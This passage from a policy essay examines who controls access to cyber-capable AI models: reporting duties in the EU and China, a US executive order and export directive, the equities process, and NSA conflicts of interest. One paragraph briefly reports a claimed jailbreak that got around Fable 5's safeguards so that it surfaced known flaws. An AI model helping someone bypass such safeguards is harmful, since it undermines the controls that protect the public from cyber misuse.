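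The network-equipment maker in the earlier example finds a flaw in its own code on 7 January 2027 and has nothing to report that day. If it learns at 9 a.m. on 1 March that criminals have used the flaw against a customer, its early warning is due by 9 a.m. on 2 March and its notification by 9 a.m. on 4 March. If it has a patch ready on 20 March, the final report is due by 3 April. The reporting duty did not require the company to fix the flaw in January or February, when a patch would have done the most good.

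The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027 and covers more of that time. Manufacturers will have to deal with vulnerabilities without delay and publish information about those they have fixed once an update is available. If they find a flaw in a component, they will have to tell its maintainer and share the relevant code for any fix they have written. A coalition member that sells products in Europe could then no longer quietly repair only its own copy of an open-source library. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act covers only products on the market, though, so it doesn't apply to a bank's private payment system.

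Since 1 September 2021, China has required any company that provides network products there to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited it. A patch will seldom exist by then, so the ministry builds up a list of flaws that attackers could still use. Researchers at the Atlantic Council reported in 2023 that these reports could reach the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence service.

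An Alibaba engineer reported the Log4j flaw to the Apache Software Foundation in 2021. That December, according to press reports, China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. An American member of Glasswing that sells its products in China might also have to tell the ministry about a flaw it finds with Mythos, depending on how the authorities apply the reporting rule to foreign suppliers.

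| | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Who receives the report | A flaw found but not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, since September 2026 | The manufacturer learns of active exploitation | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | National response team and ENISA | Voluntary |
| China, since September 2021 | The provider learns of the flaw | Two days | Industry ministry | Compulsory |
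| United States | No general federal duty for software makers; separate rules cover security incidents | None | None | Voluntary |

Members may also know of a flaw that will lower another company's share price when it becomes public. An employee who secretly trades on what the employer's scan found would probably break US insider-trading law, because the employee owes the employer a duty not to misuse its information. It is less clear whether a firm that trades on its own research breaks the law. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and shared in the profits of an investor that bet against the manufacturer's shares. A convenor could avoid the problem by forbidding members to trade on unpublished findings.

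### The objection of spring 2026

The US government does not appear to have published the request that reportedly held Glasswing back in the spring, so the evidence for it comes from anonymous officials. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of 29 April that the administration opposed giving the model to 120 companies. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, citing Bloomberg, reports that about 70 more companies would have brought the total to about 120. Officials worried about security and whether Anthropic had enough computing power.

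An Anthropic spokesperson said that computing power was not a constraint and that the company was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The spokesperson disputed one of the reported reasons but did not deny that the government had objected. On 2 June, about five weeks after the Journal's report, Anthropic admitted roughly 150 organisations, twice as many as it had reportedly planned. The company wrote that the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government, among others. Anthropic's statements show that it consulted the government before admitting members, but only the press reports support the claim that the government held back the expansion.

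### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day of the expansion. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". These are models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold set through classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides which models qualify.

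Under the executive order, a developer that takes part can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing and contains no exemption from competition law for developers or partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* reports that early drafts had a 90-day access period and that the order gives no criteria for choosing partners.

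The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate scanning to avoid duplicate work, check the flaws found, and set priorities for repair. Akrites does similar work for open-source software, but the government would convene this group. The order also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

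### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later the government used a compulsory power. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic the letter that made it withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the models without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export.

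Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, someone asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and the model found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find them too.

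The administration gave a different account, claiming that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks and that Anthropic had not responded seriously (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risk, not on a phone call (S&P Global (2026)). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. The assessment is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

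US courts protect a company's right to petition the government, even when the result harms its rivals. If a coalition member such as Amazon warns the government about a model and other customers then lose access to it, competition law will therefore rarely help those customers. Government control over access gives members a lawful way to influence who else gets the model.

The legal basis was also weak in places. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two claimed sources of authority: a statute on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that foreign military intelligence might use. The rule applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person worldwide. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software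 remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

### How the restriction ended

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios. For the next four days the Commerce Department in effect decided who could use the coalition's main model. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in force.

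On the same day, OpenAI released a new model, at first only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. OpenAI had received no public order, but Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, says that the government had asked for the limit and identifies the model as GPT-5.6. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step while it worked with officials on a process for later releases.

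Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. The letter of 26 June had recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases, but Axios found it unclear how the company had dealt with the original concern.

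An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the directive. Now that the controls are gone, a court may never decide whether they were lawful, so the government could try to impose them again. Kessler told the committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers therefore have good reason to treat the voluntary framework as nearly compulsory.

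### An unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework in August, but the White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies that had read it were large ones, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Keeping the classified tests secret makes sense because an adversary could learn from them what the government fears most, but secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who may become a trusted partner.

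The government's role in Anthropic's scheme is clearer, because Anthropic says that officials help it review every application for Specialized Access. But on its help page, Anthropic doesn't name the agency or say what it looks for and who decides if the two disagree. A rejected applicant can't tell whether Anthropic or an official turned them down. On the same page, Anthropic invites government red teams to apply for the middle tier, so a government can both help review applications and submit its own.

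### How the US government decides whether to reveal a flaw

Intelligence agencies, the military and the police use vulnerabilities to get into the computers of foreign states and criminals. If an agency reports a vulnerability to the vendor, the patch protects everyone, including the agency's targets. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a vulnerability or keep it secret. The White House published the current charter for this process in November 2017.

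An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to the process. Other agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest in it. A board then weighs how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how useful it is for intelligence or policing, and how disclosure would affect companies and allies. The board includes the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the CIA. Members vote if they cannot agree, and an agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council. If the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision at least once a year.

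Outsiders can check very little of this process. The first public figures showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had kept secret in earlier years. They did not include the number it was still keeping secret. The charter also allows agreements that bar the government from disclosing what private companies or foreign partners have shared with it. The process is executive policy, so a president can change it without Congress.

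Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. Somebody stole an NSA exploit for a Windows flaw and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month before, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw and disrupted British hospitals.

AI models make it riskier to keep a software flaw secret because others are more likely to rediscover it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a private collection of zero-days and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of them in a year. At that rate, there is a 16% chance that outsiders will find and disclose a flaw that an agency keeps secret for three years. If models raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 40%, the chance would be 78%. A board that followed its own criteria should then disclose more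 flaws, and sooner.

### A guard with its own use for exploits

The NSA director decides which models are covered. The agency also serves as secretariat for the equities process and exploits software flaws abroad. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that an intelligence agency makes this decision rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

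The NSA might be using a flaw in a popular router to watch a foreign military when the router's maker applies for access to a restricted model. With access, the maker would probably find and patch the flaw, and the agency could lose a source of intelligence. If the NSA advises on the application, it could recommend refusal for reasons that outsiders cannot examine. Officials who help the clearinghouse set priorities for repair face a similar temptation, since they could leave a useful flaw near the bottom of the list.

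Agencies can have a model for up to 30 days before other partners get it, which adds to the problem because they could use that time to search for flaws as well as to test the model. The order protects the developer's confidential information but doesn't mention the equities process or specify what should happen to flaws that agencies find. The existing process would probably cover them, with the same limits on outside scrutiny. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini also warn that the government may ask trusted partners to disclose sensitive information.

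There is no public evidence that an agency has blocked a defender to protect an exploit. The NSA also has reasons to favour repairs, since the American government runs on commercial software and the agency knows which products foreign spies are attacking. In January 2020 it announced that it had told Microsoft about a serious Windows flaw instead of keeping it secret. But the conflict of interest matters even if no agency has acted on it, because applicants have to trust decisions they can't check.

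The government is also badly placed to judge impartially who else may buy Anthropic's models, because it wants to use them itself and resents the company's terms. Axios reports that in the spring the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court over the terms on which the military could use its models, and that the defence secretary called the company's head an "ideological lunatic". Other agencies were testing Mythos at the time.

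Civilian experts could provide a counterweight, but the main group of them, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, is small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre will therefore find it hard to contradict either the NSA or the president.

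### The case for public allocation

The opposing argument is that only a public authority has the right to distribute something that affects everyone's safety. If Anthropic refuses to admit a water company and attackers then cut off a town's supply, the residents suffer, though they had no contract with Anthropic and no say in its choice of members. Voters can remove a government, courts can overturn its decisions, and legislators can summon its officials, as the House committee summoned Kessler, whereas Anthropic's managers answer mainly to the company's owners and customers.

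A public authority can also pursue aims that a supplier has no commercial reason to pursue. The executive order singles out rural hospitals and community banks, which are small customers and expensive to vet. A government could pay for their scans, or require a supplier they have in common to run one. It may also know from classified sources which of them a foreign state is preparing to attack.

The two leading developers accept part of this argument. In its statement protesting the June directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to impose security requirements on developers and help put advanced AI in defenders' hands. Neither company claims that companies alone should decide, though both would gain from clear rules and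 can afford to comply with rules that might burden a smaller rival.

The events of June reflect poorly on public control, although they don't refute the argument for it. The government acted through a letter to one company, without published reasons or a review by other agencies, so its decision had few of the features that are supposed to make public decisions legitimate. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Applicants could learn more from Anthropic's October criteria, despite their gaps, than from the government's annex.

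Congress could let a civilian agency decide who gets early access, and require it to publish its criteria, give written reasons and allow appeals to a court. The NSA could advise on threats but would have no veto, and it would have to disclose any operational interest in an applicant's products. The law could also require agencies, by default, to tell vendors about any flaws they find during their own early access to a model.

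Even a well-designed American authority would answer only to Americans. A British bank has no vote at Anthropic either, but Anthropic at least has a commercial reason to serve it. Anthropic already excludes companies under Chinese or Russian control, and Mosk observes that this restriction, though private, distributes a strategic technology along geopolitical lines much as an export control does. Moving the decision to the US government could make those divisions more rigid.
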